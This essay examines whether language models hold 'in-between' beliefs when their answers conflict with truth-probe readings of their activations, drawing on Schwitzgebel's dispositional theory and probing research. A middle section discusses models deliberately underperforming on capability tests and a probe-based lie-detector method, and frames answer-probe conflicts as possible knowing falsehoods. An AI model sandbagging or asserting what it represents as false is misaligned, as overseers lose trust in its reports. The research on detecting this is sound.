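# In-between belief in language models whose answers and internal representations conflict

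## The case to be judged: a model says one thing and a probe reads another

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. To produce each token, the network passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers who want to know whether a model represents a statement as true can ask the model, or they can use a probe, which is a classifier fitted to the activations, and see whether it classifies the statement as true or false.

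Sometimes a model answers that p, where p is any claim that can be true or false, while a probe indicates that the model represents p as false. What does the model believe about p, if it believes anything? Philosophers have met a similar puzzle in people whose words and conduct conflict. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, holds that for some of these people it is not quite right to say either that they believe p or that they lack the belief. He calls these in-between cases of believing. Whether a language model can be such a case depends partly on what a probe measures and partly on what belief is.

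### How a truth probe works

Building a probe starts with sentences known to be true or false. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use true sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and false ones of the same form, labeled 1 and 0 respectively. They feed each sentence to the model and record one layer's activations at the last token, when the model has processed the whole sentence. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 32 layers, and the activations recorded for one sentence at one layer form a vector $h$ of 4,096 numbers.

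They then subtract the average vector of the training sentences, $\mu$, and fit a logistic regression, which looks for a list of weights $w$ such that

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot (h - \mu)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a score between 0 and 1. Fitting adjusts $w$ until true sentences score close to 1 and false ones close to 0. Since $w$ has as many entries as the activation vector, it defines a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction. To classify a new statement, they record its activations, apply the same $\mu$ and $w$, and count a score above 0.5 as "true".

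A probe could memorise its training sentences, so researchers test it on others. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) uses 80 per cent of its data for training and 20 per cent for testing, and compares several kinds of classifier. One of them, the mass-mean probe, needs almost no fitting. Its direction is the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers for every model and dataset. Researchers usually measure a probe's success by its AUC (or AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

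The choice of layer can reverse a probe's reading. The probes that Poulis and colleagues fitted to plain city sentences were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But when they applied the probes from layers 4 to 10 to negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the results were almost exactly reversed, with true sentences scoring as false. Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem. The early probes were presumably detecting whether the city and country belong together, which matches the truth of a sentence only when it isn't negated.

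How much a probe reveals about the model is therefore open to dispute. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that probes trained on one set of statements also worked on others. By altering activations, they also caused a model to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is evidence that the model makes some use of what their probes detect. But *Not One Belief* (2026) repeats the caution that a probe can learn the task from its labelled examples instead of revealing what the activations encode.

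### The stated answer, and a conflict

The stated answer is what the model outputs when someone asks it whether a statement is true. Researchers can read the reply itself or, for a finer measurement, look at the probabilities the model assigns to the possible replies. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) gives the model six worked examples, offers it two options, A for "correct" and B for "incorrect", and computes $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$ from the probabilities of A and B. This score ignores the probability assigned to other tokens and, like the probe's, lies between 0 and 1.

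*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) includes the question "Is Sting a police officer?" (He is a musician, formerly of the band The Police.) Suppose, with all numbers invented for illustration, that a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.68 and "no" a probability of 0.12. The normalised score for "yes" is 0.68/0.80, or 0.85, and the model answers yes. A researcher then runs the statement "Sting is a police officer" through the model and applies a probe. The weighted sum is −2.44, which $\sigma$ converts to a score of 0.08. Let p be the claim that Sting is a police officer. The model's answer affirms p while the probe indicates not-p, which is a probe-answer conflict. It is also a probe-answer conflict if the model denies p while the probe indicates p.

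Real conflicts can be far more lopsided than this. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logic problems. For each one, the model had to answer YES or NO to whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions were valid. The other half differed from a valid one by a single edit, usually a flipped negation. The model answered YES all 1,200 times. Yet a probe on the model's activations, tested only on argument structures the probe had not been trained on, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96 and classified about 90 per cent of them correctly. At that accuracy, the probe must have classified as invalid at least 470 of the 600 invalid conclusions that the model accepted.

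Villuri and colleagues also examined why the verdict did not reach the model's answer. Just before the model answers, it computes a score for YES and a score for NO, and the higher one wins. The difference between the scores tended to be larger for valid conclusions (AUC 0.89), but it always favoured YES, so the model always answered YES. When the researchers moved the cut-off by one fitted constant, accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent. So this conflict came mostly from a heavy bias towards one reply. It would be odd to say the small model was hiding its verdict, since the verdict can be read from its output scores.

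In a higher-stakes medical example from *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B distinguished hazardous clinical cases from benign ones with an AUROC of 98.2 per cent, while the model's written replies detected only 45.1 per cent of the hazards. The paper's reported gap of 53 percentage points is doubtful, because it subtracts a detection rate, which depends on the chosen cut-off, from an AUROC, which measures ranking. Still, the replies missed more than half of the hazards, although the activations carried the information needed to catch most of them.

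### Why anyone wants a verdict on belief

Many people will want to say that the model in the Sting example is lying, or at least that it knows better. Both descriptions involve belief. Lying is usually defined as asserting something one believes to be false, and honesty as asserting what one believes. The same "yes" is a knowing falsehood if the model believes that Sting is not a police officer, and a sincere mistake if it believes that he is one.

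*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) addresses the practical problem of models that deliberately underperform on capability tests. Dingeto points out that outputs alone cannot show whether a model is hiding an answer or does not have one. The proposed method adapts a forensic technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto shows a model a question with its candidate answers and reads from its internal states which candidate it recognises as correct. Across eight models, the method reached a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, where chance is 0.25.

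"Recognises" describes something minds do, though, and a result of this kind does not by itself justify using the word. Liu and colleagues sorted conflicts between probe and answer by how confident each was. They hold that even a conflict in which both are confident is not enough to show that a model believes one thing and chooses to say another. The evidence needed to show this depends on what it takes to believe something.

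### Two accounts of belief

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. Philosophers use the word more broadly than people do in everyday speech. In their sense, it doesn't imply doubt or religious faith, and a person can believe something without thinking about it. Almost everyone believes that they have a head, for example, even while asleep. Philosophers disagree about what having this attitude consists in.

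According to representationalism, to believe p is to have an internal representation of p that plays the role of a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and thinks no more about it. Days later, a video about molluscs reminds Kai of the fact, and Kai mentions it to a child. Representationalists would say that Kai's mind contained a representation of the fact all along, and that this representation helped to cause the remark. To count as a belief, a representation must be available for drawing conclusions and for working out how to get what one wants. Representationalists differ about what else it must do. Most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of this view.

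Dispositionalism instead defines belief by what a subject is disposed to do, think and feel. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, gives the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who believes this will tend to say so when asked, go to the fridge when she wants a beer, infer that there is beer in the house, and feel surprised if she opens the door and finds none. These and countless other tendencies make up a dispositional profile, which is the whole pattern of what a subject would say, infer, choose and feel across situations, as it bears on p. To believe p is to have, near enough, the profile typical of someone who believes p. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, not even the disposition to assent to p in one's own thoughts. Schwitzgebel compares belief to a personality trait. Being hot-tempered, for example, is nothing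 more than fitting a description such as getting angry easily and cooling down slowly.

Representationalists and dispositionalists can agree about most ordinary believers. According to Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, they differ in what they leave open. Representationalists hold that belief requires a kind of internal architecture, but they say rather little about how far the stored content must guide behaviour. Dispositionalists require that belief guide behaviour, and there may or may not be a stored representation behind the beer-fetching. For the Sting model, a representationalist will ask whether what the probe detects functions as a belief, and a dispositionalist will ask what else the model would output and infer about Sting.

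### Unsure, without a belief, or in between

Three conditions are easy to run together here, because in none of them can one simply say "it believes p".

Being unsure is a matter of confidence. Philosophers often put confidence, or degree of belief, on a scale from 0 (certain that p is false) to 1 (certain that p is true), and tie the number to betting. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a degree of belief of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the restaurant is open. Someone waiting for a coin to land has a degree of belief of 0.5 that it will land heads.

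A subject lacks belief about p when it plainly believes neither p nor not-p. The clearest example is someone who has never heard of Sting and has none of the dispositions that go with either opinion about his job. The person with the coin also believes neither "heads" nor "tails", so the two conditions overlap, but she has a definite degree of confidence that would guide her bets. High confidence does not guarantee belief either. Some philosophers find it natural to say that someone who holds one ticket in a large fair lottery, and is 0.9999 confident that it will lose, does not actually believe that it will lose and regards the question as open.

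In-between belief is a borderline state in which the subject fits only part of the profile of a believer. Schwitzgebel's example is Ellen, who has studied Spanish for four years and readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly uses "anarquista" as a masculine noun when the anarchist is a man, and she would withdraw her assent to the rule if such a word came to mind, which it usually does not. She is disposed to affirm the rule with full confidence in some situations and to reject it with full confidence in others, which is different from being 60 per cent confident of it. Schwitzgebel adds that one could know everything about Ellen's dispositions and still have no right answer to whether she believes the rule.

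Averaging the two scores in the Sting example would be a mistake for the same reason. The result, about 0.47, would suggest a model with no idea either way, although the stated answer and the probe score strongly favored opposite sides. A stated answer at 0.55 and a probe score of 0.45 also meet the definition of a conflict, but such a case may involve only uncertainty.

### The possible verdicts

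Schwitzgebel lists four rivals to his own view of divided people: the subject believes what she professes, believes the opposite, shifts between the two, or believes both. Adding uncertainty and absence of belief to these five views gives seven possible verdicts on a model that answers "yes" about Sting while the probe indicates "no".

- The model believes its answer, that Sting is a police officer, and whatever the probe detects is something other than a belief.
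- The model believes what the probe reads, that Sting is not a police officer, and its answer fails to express that belief.
- The model shifts between the two beliefs as the context changes, much as Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, suggests that a divided person's degree of belief may do.
- The model believes both that Sting is a police officer and that he is not.
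- The model is unsure, with a middling degree of confidence that the answer and the probe reflect in different ways.
- The model believes nothing on the matter, whether because it lacks an attitude towards this claim or because language models have no beliefs at all.
- The model is in between, so that it is not quite right to say that it believes Sting to be a police officer and not quite right to say that it does not.

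## Schwitzgebel's case for in-between belief in divided people

Schwitzgebel published his first examples of in-between belief in 2001. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, published in journal form in 2002, sets out the theory of belief behind them, and Schwitzgebel calls it his central essay on the topic. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010) adds new examples and replies to philosophers who judge divided people differently.

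### Juliet, Kaipeng and Ben

Juliet, the main example of the 2010 paper, is a white American philosophy professor who says that all races are equally intelligent. She has studied the research critically, finds the case for equality compelling, and has defended it many times with complete sincerity. Yet when she looks over her class on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised by an excellent essay when a black student wrote it, although her black students write them as often as the others do. Her bias affects her grading and the way she runs discussions. When she helps hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is intelligent than for a white one.

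Schwitzgebel adds that Juliet may know all this about herself and be trying to change. She is therefore not lying when she defends equality, and she need not be deceiving herself.

Kaipeng has read the Stoics and is persuaded that death is not bad. He can recite the arguments and accepts them every time he goes through them. But he trembles on the battlefield, and not only because he expects pain. He also regrets the deaths of good people and tries to delay his own.

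Ben reads an email announcing that the bridge on his way to work will be shut for a month. He realises at once that he needs another route. But on each of the next two mornings, he finds himself driving towards the bridge. He doesn't allow extra time for the journey, and he asks his spouse to pick up the dry cleaning, forgetting that his new route goes past the shop.

Some of these people's contrary reactions are themselves judgments, so the conflict is not only between their thoughts and their reflexes. Juliet judges that a particular applicant is not very capable, Kaipeng judges that a friend's death is terrible, and Ben judges that the dry cleaner's is out of his way.

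### The dispositions that make up a belief

A disposition is a tendency to do something, or to enter some state, when a certain condition holds. Salt is soluble even when dry, because it would dissolve in water. Similarly, Juliet is disposed to defend racial equality even while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about something else.

Schwitzgebel sorts the dispositions that matter to belief into three kinds. Behavioural dispositions concern what a person says and does. Cognitive dispositions concern changes in the person's other mental states, such as drawing a conclusion or forming a new desire. Phenomenal dispositions are tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised or saying a sentence silently to oneself.

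Most earlier dispositional theories gave conscious experience little or no role, usually because their proponents wanted to replace talk about minds with talk about something more tangible. This left the theories open to counterexamples such as Galen Strawson's "weather watchers", imaginary beings who have beliefs and desires about the weather but are incapable of acting on them. A theory that equates belief with behavioural dispositions implies that they believe nothing. Schwitzgebel can say that they do have beliefs, since they still have the experiences and draw the inferences that go with believing, and their incapacity explains why they never act. He can mention experiences, and even other beliefs, when he describes a belief because he isn't trying to get rid of mental vocabulary.

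Schwitzgebel calls the cluster of dispositions that we associate with a belief its stereotype. The term comes from Hilary Putnam's work on the meanings of words like "tiger". Tigers are stereotypically four-legged, but a tiger that has lost a leg is still a tiger. Likewise, someone can believe p without having every disposition in the stereotype. Schwitzgebel's rule of thumb is that it is more apt to say someone believes p when she has a greater proportion of the dispositions, and when the ones she has are more central. He leaves it to judgment, guided by context, how close the match must be and in which respects.

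Schwitzgebel observes in a blog post, *How in between cases of belief differ* (2015), that people are rarely 100 per cent extravert or introvert. Someone might be outgoing with friends and silent in meetings. He holds that people often match the stereotype for a belief just as imperfectly.

### When a lapse does not count

Dispositions hold only if other things are equal. Suppose Joe believes there is beer in his fridge but, being stingy, tells a guest that he has none. The lie does not count against his belief, because his stinginess is an excusing condition, a circumstance that explains why a believer does not act as believers typically do. Rowbottom gives the example of a skater who knows the ice is thin but keeps quiet because he would enjoy watching someone fall through.

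If Joe has blacked out, or if speaking would set off a bomb, he has a clear excuse, and his silence is no evidence about what he believes. Ignorance of related facts is a less clear excuse. Schwitzgebel imagines that Joe has filled his fridge with Budweiser but does not think Budweiser is a type of beer. Joe will not offer any to a guest who asks for beer, and he has no motive to hide it. In deciding whether Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, it seems wrong either to ignore this lapse entirely or to treat him like someone who thinks the fridge is empty.

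In the clear cases, a person departs from the stereotype for a belief only in a narrow range of circumstances. Joe the miser may be silently telling himself "there is beer in my fridge" while he denies it to his guest, and he will get one when the guest leaves. But if Joe denies having beer when he is under no pressure, does not intend to lie and understands the question, we expect him to depart from the stereotype in many other ways. We would naturally conclude that he doesn't realise the beer is there.

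Schwitzgebel does not think this gives us a general rule. Saying that a lapse is excused when the overall pattern survives is close to repeating what "other things being equal" already meant. He thinks that in practice we have to judge how wide a range of circumstances the pattern fails in, and how much those circumstances matter to us.

These two judgments distinguish Juliet from a man who trembles on a glass floor high above the ground. The man still believes that the floor will hold him. His fear is a narrow and arguably excused deviation, and he does not make the related inferences and judgments that someone who doubted the floor would make. Juliet's deviations occur in her grading, hiring and conversations with strangers, and they include many judgments about particular people.

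Schwitzgebel argues against excusing Juliet by treating her implicit bias as one more circumstance that prevents her belief from showing itself. Excuses must have limits, he says, since otherwise we could save any generalisation by excusing every counterexample. Roughly, he would reject an excuse that undermines the usefulness of the generalisation it is meant to protect. If we excused all of Juliet's biased reactions, a black student who was told that Juliet believes the races are equally intelligent would learn almost nothing about how Juliet is likely to treat her.

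### The argument from vagueness

The 2010 paper builds these points into a general argument that in-between cases of belief exist. It runs as follows:

1. To believe p is to have a broad cluster of dispositions.
2. A person can have some of the dispositions in the cluster and lack others.
3. Excusing conditions explain away some of the gaps, but they cannot explain away all of them.
4. So some people have only part of the cluster, and there is something like a continuum between having all of it and having none.
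5. No sharp line divides the people on this continuum who believe p from those who do not.
6. So "believes that p" is a vague predicate, like "tall", and has borderline cases.

A vague predicate clearly applies to some things and clearly doesn't apply to others, with no exact boundary between them. When something falls in the middle, careful speakers usually neither apply the predicate nor deny it. Schwitzgebel describes a computer that is almost always stable but tends to be unstable after he has run a print job. Calling the computer stable or unstable without qualification would be equally misleading. It is best to describe when the computer crashes, and he recommends describing in-between cases of belief in the same way.

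Schwitzgebel spends the least time on the claim that there is no sharp line between believing and not believing, which he just calls plausible. Some philosophers of vagueness would reject it. They hold that even "tall" has an exact cut-off, to the millimetre, which nobody can know. If they are right, there is a hidden fact about whether Juliet believes in racial equality, and Schwitzgebel is wrong that there is nothing more to find out. His advice about how to describe her would still hold, because careful speakers could not say what that fact is.

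In standard two-valued logic every statement is either true or false, which seems to leave no room for in-between cases. Schwitzgebel is willing to use a different logic for vague subjects. For readers who are not, he suggests counting "she believes p" as true only when she determinately believes it. It is then false that Juliet believes the races are equal and false that she believes they are unequal, but true that she "in-between believes" each of these things. Without that last claim, Juliet would get the same description as someone who has never considered the question and plainly has no belief either way. This convention doesn't remove the vagueness, however, since there will also be borderline cases between determinately believing something and in-between believing it.

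The argument shows at most that some borderline cases of belief exist. Whether Juliet is one of them depends on how her dispositions divide. She affirms equality in good faith, aloud and in her own thoughts, and blatant racism shocks her. But many of her emotional reactions and spontaneous judgments about individuals fit the opposite opinion. Schwitzgebel expects that most people who accept that in-between cases are possible will find it natural to count Juliet as one.

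### Whether other theories of belief can avoid the conclusion

The argument starts from a dispositional theory of belief, but Schwitzgebel claims that the main alternatives lead to the same place.

Functionalists identify a belief by its causal role. The belief that p is a state that typically results from seeing, hearing or inferring that p, and typically leads the person to say that p, reason from it and act on it. A state can fill only part of this role. Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that people believe p if attributing this belief to them is a useful way to make sense of their behaviour. The attribution may explain some of a person's behaviour well but the rest poorly.

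Representationalists seem harder to persuade, because they often describe believing as having a sentence in a "belief box", and a sentence is presumably either in the box or out of it. Schwitzgebel replies that the box is only a metaphor, since a representation must play the right role to be a belief. The early visual system, for example, contains representations that nobody would call beliefs. Suppose a person has one representation that p and another that not-p, each with only unstable and partial connections to the rest of her thinking. He suggests that she is in between believing that p and not believing it, and that it would be a mistake to credit her with two contradictory beliefs.

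Schwitzgebel was less friendly to representationalism in his 2002 paper, where he argued that representations seem to be discrete things, either present or absent, whereas belief comes in gradations. He thought this was a real difficulty for representationalists. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) take his position to be that dispositionalists can handle in-between cases and representationalists cannot, and they dispute that dispositionalism has this advantage. If the 2010 paper is right, they have a point, because in-between belief gives us no reason to prefer one theory to the other. But it would also mean that critics of dispositionalism such as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could not dismiss in-between belief merely by refuting dispositionalism.

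### Replacing yes or no with a finer description

Schwitzgebel does answer the question, though "not quite right to say yes and not quite right to say no" can sound like a dodge. He would say that Juliet will defend equality in any argument, be shocked by open racism, tend to underrate her black students' work, and expect less wit from a black cashier. Someone who knows all this can predict her conduct far better than someone who has heard only that she does, or does not, believe the races are equally intelligent.

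According to Schwitzgebel, a single degree of confidence is often inadequate too. One reason is that two people could each be halfway between believing and not believing p but have quite different halves of the profile.

Some mixtures of dispositions, such as forgetting, are common enough to have names. When Schwitzgebel wrote the 2002 paper, he was in the middle of forgetting an old telephone number. At first he could recite it easily, later he needed some effort, and by the time of writing he needed a prompt. He thought he might one day be able only to pick it out from a list. Another familiar mixture is found in a driver who knows exactly when to turn the wheel to get into her driveway but could not tell anyone when that is. Once we recognise the pattern, we can ask what caused it and what would bring the rest of the person's dispositions into line.

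In many conversations a simple yes or no is still good enough. If we want to know which side Juliet will take in a debate, we can say that she believes in racial equality. If one black student asks another whether to take Juliet's class, it is fair to answer that Juliet doesn't think black people are as smart as white people. Schwitzgebel also gives the example of a child who has read that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but is not sure whether the Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. Her teacher could say that she believes the Pilgrims landed there in 1620 if the topic is tomorrow's quiz on dates, but might hesitate if the topic is her understanding of history. The child's state of mind is the same in both conversations, but the speakers care about different dispositions.

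This flexibility depends on in-between cases being fairly unusual. Schwitzgebel thinks talking about beliefs is useful because people who have some of the dispositions in a stereotype tend to have the others too. When we hear that Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, we can guess a lot more about him. If most people were as divided as Juliet, the stereotypes would be of little use.

### The gap between judgment and belief

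Many people will feel that Juliet believes in racial equality but fails to live up to her belief. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler defend views of this kind. Gendler holds that beliefs respond to evidence, and she uses the term "alief" for automatic and habitual responses that do not. On her view, Juliet has egalitarian beliefs and racist aliefs.

Schwitzgebel objects that the mind does not divide neatly into automatic habits and considered opinions. Habits respond to evidence too. If he starts parking in a different lot, he soon walks in the new direction when he leaves the office, sometimes without thinking about it. Considered opinions can be stubborn. Juliet's egalitarianism is tied to her liberal politics, and he suspects that many liberals would be slow to give up that opinion even if good evidence against it appeared. He adds that logic teachers spot a fallacy in a student's homework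 almost instantly, probably by the same sort of pattern recognition that people use for everything else. If intelligent thought is partly automatic, we cannot define belief by excluding automatic responses.

Schwitzgebel also argues on pragmatic grounds. He thinks there are better and worse ways of using the concept of belief, given the facts and what we care about, but not a correct metaphysics of belief to discover. The important fact here is that a person can judge that p with complete sincerity and no hesitation without the judgment spreading through the rest of her dispositions. Usually it does spread. When someone tells Schwitzgebel that John has replaced Georgia as head of his department, he immediately becomes disposed to take his questions to John and to put his forms in John's box. But opinions that involve our values take hold slowly and with effort, if at all.

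Schwitzgebel worries that calling the sincere judgment a belief, and treating the rest as a failure to act on it, would make us too comfortable, because anyone who had reached the right conclusions about race or class would then already have the right beliefs. In his own case, he sincerely says that he values his family over his work, yet he leaves for work early, comes home late, and is more elated by his growing prestige than by his son's successes at school. When his wife asks whether he really believes that family is more important, he thinks the best answer is "kind of". In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2017) likewise says that a person who fully believes something must also "walk the walk".

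The pragmatic argument has limits, some of which Schwitzgebel acknowledges. He grants that the dispute is partly about terminology. And if all that mattered were how people act in daily life, we might conclude that Juliet simply believes that black people are less intelligent. David Hunter takes this kind of view of some divided people. Schwitzgebel says that if he had to choose between the two beliefs, he would attribute the racist one to Juliet. He doesn't, because that would leave out what she endorses, how she reasons when she reflects, and which side she takes in an argument, which are also part of believing. So the pragmatic argument counts against identifying belief with sincere judgment, but the in-between verdict also depends on this additional point.

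The gap also affects how Schwitzgebel treats knowledge and sincerity. He agrees with Ben's wife, who would naturally say, "You know the bridge is closed," even though Ben doesn't fully believe it. This conflicts with the view of most epistemologists that knowing p requires believing p. Schwitzgebel suggests that knowledge is a capacity, while belief is a tendency, and Ben has the capacity to get it right even on the mornings when he does not use it. Schwitzgebel must also reject some philosophers' claim that nobody can sincerely assert p without believing p, since Juliet is perfectly sincere without fully believing what she says. He suggests that sincerity might require only that the speaker judge p to be true.

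### Rowbottom's objections to the first examples

The 2001 paper used three other examples, which Rowbottom describes and criticises. Konstantin lived across the hall from Schwitzgebel in his first year at university. Schwitzgebel had a full belief about Konstantin's surname then, and by the age of eighty he will have forgotten Konstantin altogether. In between, he will remember the name in some contexts and not in others. Roshini, who teaches fourth grade, correctly leaves out 1 when she lists the low prime numbers, but she sometimes gives her class a definition of "prime" that includes it, and she will happily agree to that definition unless pressed. Antonio feels certain that God exists when he is in church or when a child is born, and at other times feels just as strongly that God does not exist.

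Rowbottom has no fundamental objection to the idea of in-between states. He denies that these examples show that there are any.

He suggests that Konstantin's memory could stay intact but become inaccessible all at once, and that the belief would disappear at that moment. He adds that even Schwitzgebel as a student would have forgotten the name if he had been blind drunk, so by the same standard every belief would be in-between. Schwitzgebel can reply that drunkenness is an excusing condition, because a temporary shutdown of the mind is little evidence of how someone is disposed to think once it is over. The suggestion about access is weaker than it looks, because in the telephone number example access itself fades by degrees, and how much remains depends on the prompt. There need be no single moment at which the number becomes inaccessible.

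Rowbottom is more convincing about Roshini. He says that she simply has inconsistent beliefs, as even brilliant people sometimes do, and that she will have to give one of them up when she notices. This seems fair, because if failing to notice an inconsistency were enough to make a belief in-between, many ordinary beliefs would qualify. Schwitzgebel could reply that Roshini ignores her definition whenever she lists the primes, and so lacks an important part of the profile of someone who believes it. But the case is debatable, and it does not establish the general claim by itself.

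Rowbottom says that Antonio's case is about feelings, which are a poor guide to belief. He follows Frank Ramsey, who observed that people have hardly any feeling about the things they take for granted. A defender of Schwitzgebel can change the example so that Antonio's prayers, inferences and plans also vary with his situation. Rowbottom anticipates a similar change, saying that if Antonio's willingness to bet on God's existence varied with his mood, we could say that his degree of belief is very sensitive to context. He later defended this analysis in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift*.

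He also asks how anyone could measure the "proportion" of stereotypical dispositions a person has if the list of them never ends. Schwitzgebel agrees that the list can go on indefinitely, so he cannot mean a literal fraction. He can reply that we compare people's honesty or patience without counting their dispositions. This reply is enough to defend the concept, but it doesn't provide a procedure for settling disagreements about which dispositions are central.

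None of these objections applies directly to the vagueness argument, which does not rely on the three examples. Juliet is also a better example than Roshini, because Juliet's dispositions are divided over a single claim and stay divided after she notices the conflict.

### Self-deception

Philosophers have long argued about divided minds under the heading of self-deception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception*, they still disagree about whether self-deception involves belief or some other attitude.

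The 2002 paper gives the example of Geraldine, whose teenage son Adam smokes marijuana. Over lunch she criticises a friend whose daughter uses drugs, and sincerely denies that Adam has any such problem. But she is frightened and suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and when he denies smoking, she can tell he is lying. In one mood she would tell her therapist that he smokes, but in another she would sincerely take it back.

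Philosophers disagree about self-deceived people in much the same way as they do about other divided people. Schwitzgebel thinks it is inaccurate to say either that Geraldine believes Adam smokes or that she believes he doesn't. If she believes one thing at lunch and the other at two in the morning, he asks, what does she believe while she is absorbed in a client's account and not thinking about Adam?

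Eric Funkhouser similarly argued in 2009 that when the conflict in a self-deceived person is deep enough, there is no fact about what that person believes. Schwitzgebel says that this treatment of self-deception seems to him "about right". Both can accept that there are facts about when Geraldine will defend Adam, when she will accuse him, and what she fears when he is out late. They need only deny that there is a fact about whether she really believes that he smokes.

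## What a dispositional account makes of a probe reading

We can tell without a brain scan that Juliet and Geraldine are divided, because everything that counts for or against their beliefs lies in what they say, feel, infer and do. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, defends this way of judging belief and applies it to machines. His position implies that a probe reading is at most indirect evidence of what a model believes.

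### Belief as a surface property

Superficialism about a property is the view that superficial facts alone make something have that property. Superficial facts are those people can readily observe, as opposed to some class of deeper facts, and the boundary between them can fall in different places. If human beauty is skin-deep, the boundary is the skin. A superficialist about cats might put the boundary further in, counting an animal with a cat's organs as a cat even if its DNA is nothing like a cat's.

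Schwitzgebel treats the surface of belief as the behavioural, cognitive and phenomenal dispositions in a believer's profile. He adds that "neural states and low-level functional architecture are not part of the surface." For example, someone believes that plaid dungarees are hideous if she calls them hideous, refuses to wear them and feels revolted at the sight of them, robustly and in a wide variety of situations. This holds whatever kind of brain produces the pattern, and even if something other than a brain produces it.

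One of Schwitzgebel's arguments is practical. Suppose Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan has all the same dispositions but a very different internal architecture. If we kept the word "belief" for Trina and invented "schmelief" for Jordan, we would soon want a third word for what the two have in common. That word would be the most useful of the three, because we could apply it to new acquaintances without knowing how they work inside. Schwitzgebel thinks its meaning is what we meant, or should have meant, by "belief" all along.

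The argument shows that we need a word for the shared pattern, but a word for the architecture could still be useful, and psychologists may well want one. Schwitzgebel doesn't object to studying architecture, only to building the details of human architecture into a concept that we also want to apply to aliens and machines, because this would rule out belief in AI systems before anyone had looked at what they do.

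### From a conflict to a verdict

A language model's activations are the closest thing it has to neural states. A probe classifies these activations, so a probe reading describes the model's internal state, whereas the stated answer manifests one of the model's behavioural dispositions.

A conflict between a model's answer and a probe reading is therefore not enough to show that the model's dispositional profile is divided. A profile is divided only if some of the subject's dispositions fit the belief that p and others don't. Juliet's profile, for example, includes both her sincere arguments for equality and her grading, which conflicts with them. If all we know about a model is that it says p and that a probe indicates not-p, we know of one disposition that fits the belief that p and none that conflicts with it.

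The nearest human parallel is a thought experiment in Schwitzgebel's *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012). A 22nd-century brain scanner finds a sentence stored in the "belief box" of a woman called Andi, which translates as "giraffes are born six feet tall". But if asked, Andi would say that newborn giraffes are probably no more than three feet tall. If she saw a picture of a giraffe the height of a man, she would assume it was not a newborn, and if a zookeeper told her that giraffes are born six feet tall, she would be surprised. She is not under threat, and she knows what "three" means. Schwitzgebel concludes that she does not believe giraffes are born six feet tall, despite the stored sentence.

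Most people will probably agree about Andi. But in her story we know all of her relevant dispositions, and they all support the same verdict. Researchers who find a probe-answer conflict usually know little more than how the model answers a certain kind of question. If a scanner had found the sentence in Andi's head before anyone had spoken to her about giraffes, we could reasonably have expected her to say that they are born six feet tall. Likewise, a probe reading can be a reason to expect a model to answer, infer or act in certain ways that nobody has tested yet.

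How good a reason a probe reading gives for ascribing a belief depends on facts that the probe's accuracy does not reveal. A score of 0.1 for p means that the activations for p resemble those for the false sentences in the probe's training data, not that the model will act as if p only 10 per cent of the time. To learn how well the score predicts the model's behaviour, researchers have to record that behaviour too. Experiments that alter activations, like those of Marks and Tegmark, are more informative than accuracy alone because they show that what the probe detects affects the model's output.

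Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, also hold that findings about a model's insides need grounding in its behaviour. They borrow an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish locate objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Researchers had been studying the fish with electrical signals that covered the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that such signals come mostly from other fish, while prey produce much narrower ones. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede think that probing a model without studying its behaviour carries a similar risk. They go further than Schwitzgebel in wanting researchers to largely set aside the question of whether models have mental states.

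### Belief without experience

Schwitzgebel's account is complicated to apply to machines because a believer's profile includes phenomenal dispositions, such as the tendency to feel surprise. He says scientific consensus and popular opinion both strongly favour the view that AI systems are not yet meaningfully conscious. He expects this consensus to break before long and then be hard to restore, because every test for consciousness relies on assumptions that some experts reject.

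He says a system without conscious experience can at best be an in-between believer. It might have all the behavioural dispositions of someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France, but it would lack an important part of the profile.

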